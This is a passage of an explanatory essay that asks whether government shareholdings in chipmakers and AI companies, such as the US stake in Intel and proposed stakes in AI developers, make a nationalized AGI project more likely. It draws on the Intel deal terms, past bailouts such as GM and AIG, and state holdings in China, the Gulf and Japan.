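# Does state ownership of chipmakers and AI companies make a nationalized AGI project more or less likely?

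## What is a nationalized AGI project, and what does a government get when it buys shares?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The AI developers that train the most capable models today, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, belong to private investors, and their managers decide what to build and when. A nationalized AGI project would move their most important decisions to a government. People who discuss the idea often think of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the atomic bomb, but a state could also gain control of these decisions by buying, seizing or hiring a developer.

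In August 2025, the American chipmaker Intel (2025) announced that the US government would take 9.9 percent of its stock as a passive owner. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the government had put that amount into company stakes by July 2026. By then, stakes in AI developers were also under discussion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, quoted President Trump telling reporters in June, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." In July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that US sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds, receive a 5 percent stake in each leading AI company. A Senate bill goes much further and would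 require certain AI companies to give half their equity, with votes and board seats attached, to a government fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The White House had published no details of its own plans by July.

Whether buying shares brings a government closer to running an AGI project depends on what rights the shares carry and which company issued them.

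### From chip factory to AI developer

A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and adjusting them until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and the machines to run them has the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to training: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Compute here means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track, but chips are physical objects that a government can count, find and withhold. Only a handful of companies can make the best chips.

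The supply chain for AI chips starts with the Dutch company ASML, which makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. One manufacturer, TSMC, uses these machines to make nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that goes with them. The companies that design the chips usually don't manufacture them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and that its chips provide over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use.

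The next companies in the chain buy chips by the hundred thousand and put them in data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. AI developers are at the end of the chain. Some, such as Google DeepMind, belong to a data-centre owner and presumably use mostly its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic grew by renting compute, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions reports that both want their own.

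Governments own little of this hardware. In 2019, public bodies, including universities, owned about 60 percent of the AI supercomputer capacity recorded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). By 2025, their share had fallen to about 15 percent, and companies' share had risen to about 80 percent. These figures measure only ownership, and public bodies can also rent machines. Still, they suggest that a government wanting to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would, for now, need private hardware as well as private staff.

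Intel makes chips, so owning its shares doesn't give a government a say in whether an AI developer starts a training run. A stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would be a stake in the company that makes that decision. The Intel shares could matter indirectly if the government could make Intel refuse chips to a developer, but that threat works only when the developer can't buy elsewhere. Intel's customers can, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips.

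### Income, information and decisions

A government that buys shares in a company can get at least three things: income, information and power over decisions. The income is dividends and any profit from selling the shares. The information is what the company knows but has not published, such as board papers, test results and plans. Power over decisions means being able to make the company act or stop it from acting. A government can get any of these without the others, and the legal form of its holding determines which it gets.

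| Form of holding | Income | Information | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Dividends and resale profit, in proportion to its size | What any outside investor can read, unless the contract adds more | No independent say |
| Voting stake | The same | More, if a board seat comes with it | A vote on directors and major proposals |
| Majority | More than half of any dividends | What the board sees, through the directors it elects | Choice of the board, and so of the chief executive |
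| Warrant | None until the holder uses it | None | None until the holder uses it |
| Golden share | Usually none | Depends on the terms | A veto over named decisions |

A passive stake is a holding without board seats or independent use of votes. The government's stake in Intel is passive. It has no information rights and must, with some exceptions, vote as Intel's board recommends. Intel publishes its accounts and risk reports, so the lack of information rights matters less there than it would in a company whose shares do not trade on an exchange. Fortune found no public securities filings for the government's stakes in unlisted firms such as Vulcan Elements and xLight, so a passive owner of that sort of company might learn only what it had negotiated the right to know. The income from a stake is also hard to track, because federal budget rules treat a share purchase as spending and have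 very few provisions for recording returns.

Ordinary shares normally carry votes, and a state can use them. In *Evaluating a new tool*, Datta gives the Reconstruction Finance Corporation as the American precedent. Congress created this agency to rescue banks in the Depression, and by the mid-1930s it owned stakes in about half of the nation's banks, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. Datta says the agency used its votes to cap pay and replace company officers. A majority shareholder has more power because it can normally elect the board. The government held a majority of General Motors after putting in nearly $50 billion during the financial crisis for roughly 60 percent of the company, and it lost about $10 billion when it sold, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

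A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. It pays no dividends and carries no votes, as AccountingTools' *Stock warrant definition* explains, so a government that receives one at first gains only a chance of profit. The US government took warrants when it supported Chrysler in 1980 and made about $300 million on them. But a warrant's conditions can also deter a company from certain actions. The one Intel issued takes effect only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business, which makes such a sale more expensive for the other shareholders without the government casting a vote.

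Unlike a passive stake, a golden share gives its holder a veto over named decisions, whatever its size. When the US government let a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel, it received a golden share that carries one board seat and a veto over moving the headquarters, sending jobs or production abroad, cutting promised investment and closing certain plants (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The share pays no dividend and has no other votes. Five months later, Trump used it to put a Commerce Department lawyer on the board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). The government can therefore block decisions at a steelmaker in which it has no economic ownership, while at Intel, where it agreed to buy almost a tenth of the shares, it has no board seat and only a few votes it can cast freely.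 The holder of a veto can keep a plant open but cannot order the company to build a new one.

These are all formal rights, and they don't show how much influence a government has over a company whose shares it holds. The government also taxes, regulates, subsidizes and buys from that company, and managers know it. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing on the deal, warned investors about this combination of shareholding and "substantial additional powers" over the laws that bind the company.

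### When does a project count as government-led?

In the strict sense, nationalization means that a state takes majority ownership or full operating control of an existing company. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) argued that the US government would treat this as a last resort. Instead, it would gradually increase its control over AI developers through rules, contracts and pressure while ownership stayed private, which they called soft nationalization. They sketched thirteen groups of policy levers. Buying shares is one lever, and others include oversight of daily operations, limits on customers and security rules for staff. When a reader doubted that full nationalization was so unlikely, they replied that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it.

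The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes a similar argument two years later. It treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum and says it is more useful to ask who has custody of the model, who can authorize its release and who has the final say over its use. That seems right as a description, but estimating how likely a government-led project is requires defining when one has begun, and a continuum doesn't provide that point.

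The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supplied one for a forecasting exercise. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, count a project as government-led only if the government does both of these things:

- it decides whether and when development of the model starts and stops;
- it acquires the final model, and so decides how, or whether, to deploy it.

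A government meets the first part if it has formal authority over starting and stopping, even if a private company does all the training. Officials do not have to choose the data or the technical settings. To meet the second part, the government needs a copy of the model that it can use as it sees fit, though the developer may keep another. Strict regulation does not qualify, and neither does acquiring a model that a company has already finished on its own initiative.

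The IAPS test uses the milestone "AIR-10", an AI system that speeds up leading teams' algorithm research tenfold. Such a system might not be AGI, because it could still be poor at much other intellectual work. The test's two conditions apply unchanged to AGI, and a government-led AGI project is one that meets both. Neither condition concerns motive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. A project could meet both IAPS conditions without any such ambition.

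Three invented cases show how little the test has to do with shares.

Suppose a sovereign wealth fund owns 45 percent of a developer, but the law bars the fund from technical decisions. The managers complete a training run and sell access to the model, and the Pentagon pays for a subscription like any other customer. The state is the largest shareholder and receives substantial dividends, but it controls neither the training run nor the model, so the project fails both parts of the test.

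A project can be government-led even if the government owns no shares in the developer. Suppose the Department of Energy signs a contract with a developer, and an official at the department tells the company when to begin the training run and can order it to stop. When training ends, the department receives the weights on its own machines, to use as it likes. Every engineer works for the company, and private shareholders keep the profit.

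The last case is closer to the borderline. The government has a golden share that lets it veto any training run above a certain size but gives it no right to the model. Anderson-Samways and Delaney discuss a similar case, in which a president can halt a company's run but does not take the model. They don't count this as a government-led AGI project because the government acquires nothing. They also exclude a law that makes companies hand over militarily important models when officials had no part in the training. But they add that the two combined could meet the definition. A veto plus a disclosure law might therefore amount to a government-led AGI project, even if the government owned no ordinary shares and there was no single act of nationalization.

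Ownership matters more directly at the top of the scale, where Anderson-Samways and Delaney class any lab that a government agency majority-owns as a government lab. Buying 51 percent of a developer would therefore change its category immediately, but it would not be a government-led project until officials took charge of training and of the model. They reserve "nationalization" for a takeover in the middle of a project. This is narrower than ordinary usage and helps explain why nationalization made up only 4 percentage points of their panel's 34 percent estimate for a government-led project.

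### Five paths and one question

States have come to own companies in several ways, and the ways differ in how much control follows.

- On the **rescue** path, the state takes shares because a company is failing.
- On the **stepwise buyout** path, it raises its stake in stages until it owns the company.
- In an **emergency takeover**, it takes control at once by law or decree, often in war.
- With a **standing stake**, it holds shares for years without running the company.
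- With an **input monopoly**, it owns a material or machine that every developer needs, and can influence them all without owning any of them.

The question is whether a government-led AGI project would be more or less likely if the government held no shares. This is a question about cause, which is easy to confuse with evidence. Suppose alarm about China leads Washington to buy shares in an AI developer one year and take over its training runs the next. An observer who saw the purchase would have been right to think a takeover more likely. But if the alarm alone caused the takeover, cancelling the purchase would not have prevented it.

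The comparison should also account for what would have happened if the government had not bought shares. Most of the money for the Intel stake came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid, and in exchange for the shares it released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant agreement. Without the purchase, the government would have kept more of its conditions on Intel but owned no shares.

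## What do governments already own in chipmaking and AI?

By November 2026, the US government had bought into 40 companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes holdings in industries including chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy, but does not mention AI development. The Intel stake is the largest and best documented. If the government ever buys into an AI developer, its lawyers will probably start from the Intel contract.

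### The Intel deal, term by term

On 22 August 2025, the US Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion, and Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares in return. Intel had already been waiting for this money, which came from two sources. The larger was a grant under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States, and the other was Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. The shares come to 9.9 percent of Intel on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares the company would have to issue if everyone with a right to new shares used it, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025).

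The price in the headlines, $20.47 a share, is an average of two prices.

| Part of the deal | Government pays | Intel issues | Price per share | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grant | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million shares | $20.74 | None left; both sides completed this part on 27 August 2025 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million shares | $20.00 | Shares leave escrow as the government pays |
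| Warrant | $4.8 billion, if used in full | Up to 240.5 million shares | $20.00 | Intel's holding in its foundry business falls below 51 percent within five years |

More than a third of the government's Intel shares started in escrow, where a third party keeps them until a condition is met. If Secure Enclave money is still unpaid when the programme ends, for whatever reason, Commerce gets half of the shares left in escrow without paying for them, and Intel cancels the other half. Even if the government had paid nothing under Secure Enclave, it would still have collected about 79 million shares.

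The foundry business in the last row is the part of Intel that makes chips for other companies. In early November 2026, when Intel traded at around $55, the warrant would have let the government buy shares for $20 each, for a profit of about $8.5 billion at the other shareholders' expense. The higher the share price, the more the warrant deters Intel from selling the foundry.

The government has no board seat, but its duty to vote with the board has exceptions. It can vote as it likes on three kinds of proposal:

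- those that would break the share agreement or the warrant;
- those that would seriously hamper Intel in carrying out the agreement;
- those that would end, or "materially and adversely impact", Intel's relationship with the US government.

The last exception is the broadest. It would presumably cover a shareholder proposal that Intel stop working for the military. But the government can use it only when a matter goes to a shareholder vote, and large companies put few operating decisions to a vote.

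Commerce could not sell any shares for the first year. Since late August 2026 it has been able to sell those it has received, but only in broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks spread the shares among many buyers, so it can't sell the whole block to a single company it favours.

### What the government gave up, and how it got the shares

President Trump announced that the United States had paid nothing for its Intel shares, which he valued at about $11 billion. According to Intel's filing, the price was $8.87 billion. The government had already promised Intel that money as a grant, so its real concession was dropping most of the grant's conditions.

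The original grant agreement, from November 2024, released money as Intel's building projects reached milestones. It also entitled Commerce to part of the cash a project earned above a set threshold and imposed rules on how Intel treated its workforce. On 27 August 2025, the two sides amended the agreement to remove the milestones, the cash sharing, and all workforce rules except those required by law. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and it received the full $5.695 billion that day. It still can't use the money for dividends or share buybacks, and it remains subject to the CHIPS Act's limits on expanding factories in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign entities.

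The Commerce Department exchanged a claim on the profits of particular factories for a share in all of Intel, and it could no longer withhold payment when a factory ran late. Under these documents, the government had more say over what Intel built before it became a shareholder than afterward.

Court papers from a shareholder lawsuit show how Intel's board came to agree to the deal. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes WIRED's reporting on them. Early in August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and the two met in the Oval Office on 11 August. Later that month David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but he said that a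 refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. He also urged Intel to consider what the government's goodwill would be worth to it, for example in its dealings with customers. The directors did not find the proposed terms attractive, according to the minutes of their meeting, but they approved the deal two days later.

The shareholder, Richard Paisner, alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. The notes and minutes are Intel's own records, and Commerce did not respond to WIRED's request for comment.

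If the notes are accurate, the government's leverage over Intel in this case came before its ownership stake. The government owned no Intel shares when Shapiro made that call. It had grants it had not yet paid, influence over customers, and a president who had just demanded the chief executive's resignation, and it used these to obtain almost a tenth of the company.

The passive terms may not be permanent. Intel warned investors that Commerce can amend the agreement on its own to comply with later changes in federal law. It seems a future Congress could pass a law directing the government to use its votes, and Commerce could then rewrite the voting clause. Intel also warned that a court or a later administration could find the transaction unauthorized and undo it, and that Commerce is the only agency the contract binds.

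The US government's Intel shares have been a good but volatile investment so far. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow, at about $61 billion at their record close in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is well over twice the $8.87 billion the government exchanged for them. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had said the purchase was "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", according to Fortune, and the administration went on to buy much more.

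### From one chipmaker to forty companies

The largest batch of technology stakes came on 21 May 2026. The Department of Commerce signed preliminary letters of intent to give nine companies $2.013 billion from the CHIPS Act's research funds for work on quantum computers, which use quantum states of matter to do certain calculations beyond the reach of ordinary computers. IBM would receive $1 billion to set up a subsidiary that makes superconducting wafers for quantum computers. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, would receive $375 million for a foundry that can produce several competing designs. Atom Computing, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti would each receive up to $100 million, and Diraq up to $38 million. Commerce made "a minority, non-controlling equity stake in each company" a condition of the money.

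These stakes can be very small. Commerce's stake in GlobalFoundries is roughly 1 percent, according to VermontBiz's *GlobalFoundries launches Quantum Technology Solutions, US to take 1% stake in GF*. The company's award became a definitive agreement in September, and Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award for quantum semiconductor R&D* (2026) reports that the money depends on milestones over five years. Commerce dropped this kind of condition at Intel but kept it at GlobalFoundries while also taking shares. Its loss of control at Intel therefore came from the terms of that deal rather than from share ownership itself.

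Two later batches came closer to AI. In June, the Department of Commerce (2026) took a minority stake in SandboxAQ to support its search for new semiconductor materials. SandboxAQ builds AI models for scientific uses and does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build general-purpose models. On 29 July, the Department of Commerce (2026) announced seven more letters of intent, worth $874 million, for research on what it called the compute supply chain: optical components, chip packaging, memory and new processor designs. An official said the work would help American industry run complex AI workloads. Commerce again required a minority stake in every recipient.

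Counts of the whole portfolio vary with their date and what they include. Fortune reported 30 deals worth $26.7 billion on 26 July. Four days later, *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, listed 37 deals worth $27.6 billion. The seven letters of 29 July account for the whole difference. The libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes the purchases, counts companies rather than deals. Its *Government Ownership Dashboard* includes pending deals, unused warrants and the U.S. Steel golden share, but leaves out investments by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal development bank, because Congress expressly allowed it to own minority stakes.

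By Cato's count, the pace of the US government's equity deals quickened in the autumn. *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* (Smitson, 2026) reports 34 as of 2 October, and the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (2026) reports 40 three weeks later. The total of 40 covers companies in which the government has or expects some right of ownership, and it holds shares in fewer than 40 today.

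Klaassen argues that the purchases differ from past bailouts because they "are bids for control, without an exit strategy". The lack of an exit strategy fits Intel well, since the government still owned its whole block in November, more than two months after it became free to sell. The description "bids for control" fits U.S. Steel, and perhaps the Pentagon's new stake in a tungsten company, which Smitson compares to a golden share. It doesn't fit a 1 percent holding in GlobalFoundries or a block of Intel votes that mostly follow the board, unless Klaassen means the informal kind of control that the Intel court papers describe.

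No single office manages the US government's shareholdings. By Hillman's count, Commerce had 24 of the deals at the end of July, the Defense Department seven, the Development Finance Corporation six and the Energy Department two, with some apparent overlap. Fortune found no consolidated ledger, and only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares. By contrast, when Congress set up the 2008 bank rescue fund, it also created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. An administration that wanted to use its shareholdings together, for example to steer chips towards a single national AI project, would first have to coordinate agencies that hold different rights under different laws.

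The government would also have few AI chips to direct through its portfolio. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018, quantum computers do not train today's AI models, and Intel plays only a small part in making the chips that do. The portfolio contains none of the companies that control the tightest bottlenecks in the AI supply chain: ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and the three big memory makers. The closest holding is xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for lithography machines. If it succeeds, it will supply an important component, but it would take years for every AI developer to depend on it.

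### A share of sales without a share of the company

The US government also takes money from chip companies it does not own. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there if the government received 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January 2026 the administration turned to a 25 percent import tariff, which applies when the chips pass through the United States on their way to buyers abroad.

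These payments are revenue, although news reports often list them beside the Intel shares. They give the government no votes, no claim on Nvidia's other profits and no stake to sell later. The government's power over the sales comes from export law and does not depend on the payments. If anything, the arrangement discourages a national AGI project, because the government earns more when more computing power goes to Chinese customers, while a government racing to build AGI first would want to keep the chips at home.

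### Proposals for shares in AI developers

Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to AI developers. In 2026 politicians and executives began to discuss government shares in the developers themselves. The plans differ widely in how much power they would transfer.

In an April 2026 policy paper on how governments could spread the gains from AI, OpenAI made an early proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, even those who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. The fund would buy a range of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to the public. OpenAI left it to policymakers and companies to work out where the initial money would come from. The plan is to distribute income, which the fund could do without shareholder voting rights.

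In July, the Financial Times reported on the idea of a 5 percent government stake in every leading AI company. Such a stake would give the government little formal power because of how the developers are controlled. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. Google's founders have just over half the votes at its parent, Alphabet, through a special class of shares. A holder of 5 percent of the ordinary stock could not choose the directors at any of the three, even with full voting rights.

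Anthropic was absent from the talks about the 5 percent plan, which is supposed to cover the whole industry. A developer that gives away 5 percent of its equity while a competitor gives away none puts its own shareholders at a disadvantage, so the offer makes most sense if every company joins. The government could try to persuade the others or press them as it pressed Intel, but AI developers aren't waiting on billions of dollars in CHIPS Act grants that it could withhold. If persuasion and pressure failed, it would need a law to make them join.

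Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a bill that would put half the equity of certain AI companies into a government fund. It is the only one of these plans that would give the government power over company decisions as well as money. The fund would hold exactly half the votes, so it could block any proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. But with the remaining shares spread among many investors, it would win almost any contested vote. At a company such as OpenAI, where shareholders don't choose the directors in the usual way, the board seats the bill provides would matter more than the votes. Sanders wants the public to share in the wealth and to have a say in how companies use the technology. His bill could bring the government close to controlling a training run even if nobody in Congress intends to start a national AGI project.

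President Trump has spoken warmly of a partnership with AI companies, but he has not said whether the government's shares would carry votes. He and Sanders agree that the public should own part of the industry, but they may disagree about what powers ownership should give the government. The Intel contract, which requires the government to vote with the board, suggests that their versions could differ greatly. Neither version had become law by November 2026, and Klaassen's description of the government's holdings still included no AI developers.

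### Countries where the state owns more

China has been buying into chipmaking for much longer. In 2014, the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024, worth about $47 billion at the time. The third fund is larger than all the American deals in Hillman's July count combined. The finance ministry and the large state banks are among its backers. The Big Fund has invested in SMIC, the country's most advanced contract chipmaker, and another state-owned company is also a leading shareholder.

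China's best-known AI developers have mostly private owners. A hedge fund, High-Flyer, founded and financed DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in January 2025. Alibaba trains the Qwen models and ByteDance the Doubao models. Some state investors do fund AI developers, and funds belonging to several cities invested in Zhipu in 2025. But the central government's usual stake in an internet company is a "special management share" of only about 1 percent in a subsidiary. In 2021, a company with state backers took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit and appointed one of its three directors. In 2023, a state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba unit.

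These shares resemble the American golden share more than the Intel stake, since their value lies in the board seat and the powers that come with it. They grew out of the state's concern with online media, and their holders have focused mostly on what the platforms publish. It's unclear how much the shares affect the training of AI models, but the state has other ways to learn about that training. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with intelligence work, developers must register public chatbots with regulators, and large companies have Communist Party committees.

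The Gulf states, by contrast, have put public money into each stage. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi created in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic and helped fund Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with close ties to the ruling family, is building a large data-centre campus in the emirate, and OpenAI is to be a major customer. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and develops Arabic-language models. Both countries depend on American permission for their chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

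Abu Dhabi has also trained its own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and the larger Falcon 180B that September, and each led a public ranking of openly available models for a time. A government body decided when to train the models and owned the results, so both were government-led projects under the two conditions of the IAPS test, though neither was AGI. The institute trained both models on chips rented from Amazon, without having to take over a company or own the hardware.

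Japan's main investment in chipmaking is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with backing from eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony. It plans to mass-produce leading-edge chips by 2027 using technology from IBM. The government has promised subsidies of well over a trillion yen, and in early 2026 a public agency invested a further 100 billion yen in shares. The agency also received a golden share, which protects against a sale or change in strategy that could harm national security. Rapidus is meant to return Japan to advanced chip manufacturing after decades of decline. The state has not taken comparable holdings in the country's AI developers.

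### Does owning compute lead to leading in AGI?

So far, the countries with the largest public holdings in chips or computers do not have the strongest government-led AI projects, which suggests that state ownership does not naturally lead to state leadership in AI. A state that wants to train frontier models also needs suitable machines and people who know how to use them. China had owned large parts of its chip industry for a decade when DeepSeek, a private company, produced R1, the model that drew the world's attention. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Japan's publicly funded Fugaku was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022. In 2024, researchers used it to train a Japanese language model with 13 billion weights, which was useful but far smaller than the leading models of the time. Fugaku's builders designed it for scientific simulation, and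 its processors are not well suited to AI.

The Falcon models are further evidence of this. Abu Dhabi did best in the public rankings while it was renting compute. It has since acquired far more compute, but the leading American and Chinese developers have pulled ahead of it.

A state-backed institute seemed to be ahead in June 2021, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. But size was a poor measure of ability, and private companies were soon making China's most capable models. Some of them employed researchers who had worked on the academy's projects. The government did not bring AI development under public ownership, although it had money, a working institute and wide powers over the companies.

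This is decent evidence against the idea that buying chipmakers leads governments to own AI developers. The Chinese government could hold shares in SMIC for ten years without having to nationalize DeepSeek. It is much weaker evidence about the future effects of these stakes.

The few cases of state ownership differ in nearly every other way. China and the Gulf states, for example, have had to work under American export controls, which limit the chips they can buy. If their public projects lag behind, the cause could be poor access to hardware rather than state ownership. Heavy state ownership may also be a result of weakness rather than its cause, since a government whose companies are behind in an industry has more reason to buy into it, as Japan did with Rapidus.

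Second, governments made all of these choices when AI models were commercial products with some military uses. A government that left DeepSeek in private hands in 2025 might decide differently about a company on the verge of AGI, because more would be at stake. A decade of quiet shareholding in chipmakers is not evidence of what it would choose.

Ownership is also a poor measure of what the Chinese state can do. A state-backed company owns 1 percent of one ByteDance subsidiary, a smaller stake than Washington holds in Intel, but almost nobody who follows either country believes that Beijing has less power over ByteDance than Washington has over Intel. If Beijing decides to direct a private developer's training runs and take the finished model, it will have the legal and political means to do so without buying another share, and its holdings in the company may not change.

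## How could a minority stake lead to government control of AGI development?

The US government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel, which comes with a duty to vote with the board, doesn't give it control of Intel or of a training run at OpenAI. For the American stakes to lead to a government-led AGI project, something more has to happen after the purchase. A company the government has invested in might run out of money and need more from the state. Officials might reuse the contract they wrote for a chipmaker, and the experience they gained with it, on an AI developer. Politicians might get used to public ownership and ask for much more of it. Or the government might try to use its shares in a chip factory to decide who gets chips. In each case, it matters whether the shares helped cause the outcome or it would have happened without them.

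### Rescue

Suppose the government owns 5 percent of an AI developer that loses money every quarter. Private investors stop funding the developer, so it asks the government, which provides the money in exchange for more shares. Six months later the developer needs money again, and after a few rounds the government owns most of the company and elects its board.

Governments have taken over failing companies before. Britain took over the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971, and the United States did the same on a large scale during the financial crisis. According to GAO's *Financial Assistance* (2010), an audit for Congress, eight large companies received more than $447 billion in exceptional support between autumn 2008 and June 2010, and the government came to own part of them. The government was most involved in the carmaker General Motors, the insurer AIG, and the mortgage companies Fannie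 Mae and Freddie Mac.

| Company | Public money | Largest stake | Directors the government designated, June 2010 | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | $50.2 billion | 60.8 percent, July 2009 | 10 of 13 | 32 percent after November 2010, zero in December 2013 |
| AIG | $182.3 billion committed | 92 percent, January 2011 | 2 of 13 | Zero in December 2012 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Up to $100 billion each at first, later effectively uncapped | Warrants for 79.9 percent of each | 10 of 10 at each | None by November 2026 |

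The US government removed GM's chief executive when it was the company's lender, before it became an owner. The Treasury lent GM $13.4 billion in December 2008 and demanded a recovery plan before it would lend more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*. At the end of March 2009, President Obama rejected the plan and his administration removed the chief executive, Rick Wagoner. GM could hardly have survived without the next loan. The Treasury lent it $2 billion in April and $4 billion in May, then provided another $30 billion after GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June. The government received its 60.8 percent of the new company in July.

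AIG also needed several rounds of money. The Federal Reserve opened an $85 billion credit line on 16 September 2008 and committed another $37.8 billion three weeks later, according to a timeline from the US Treasury (2012). By October 2009 the government owned 77.9 percent of the company, the law professor Edward Rock said in a lecture that month. But it had designated only two directors, and trustees appointed by the Federal Reserve were responsible for selling its stake. The stake rose to 92 percent when officials reorganized the rescue in January 2011, and the Treasury had sold all of it less than two years later. The US Treasury's *Treasury Now Owns Zero Shares of AIG Common Stock* reports that the government gained $22.7 billion overall. By contrast, the government lost $10.5 billion on GM.

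Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee about half of American mortgage debt, are the case in which government control has lasted. In July 2008 Congress widened their regulator's power to take them over, and on 6 September the regulator did so. It has held the powers of their directors, officers and shareholders ever since. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, a limit it later doubled and then effectively removed, according to Georgetown's Steers Center. In return it received preferred shares and warrants, which the US Treasury (2026) lists as expiring in September 2028. The government's control comes from the regulator's powers, so it would control both companies just as fully without the warrants.

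Ending government control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has proved hard. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* that in October 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to tackle the companies' ownership in the next year or the year after. By November the campaign to privatize them had collapsed, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026). One obstacle is that the Treasury's preferred shares entitle it to $400 billion, while the two companies had a combined net worth of $179 billion in early 2026 (Real Estate Roundtable, *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance*).

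These rescues show that a government can go from no ownership to control of a company within months. But the government owned no stake in GM, AIG, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac before rescuing them, and GAO traces all its holdings in them to the aid. The rescues are therefore not evidence that a small stake leads to control.

The banks are a better test because the minority stakes came first. From October 2008 the Treasury bought preferred shares, which usually carry no vote, in banks it considered viable. The programme had more than 700 participants at its peak, but only two, Citigroup and Bank of America, later received money from a second programme for institutions at risk of losing the market's confidence. Bank of America bought back its preferred shares in December 2009. The government ended up with 26 percent of Citigroup's common stock but designated no directors.

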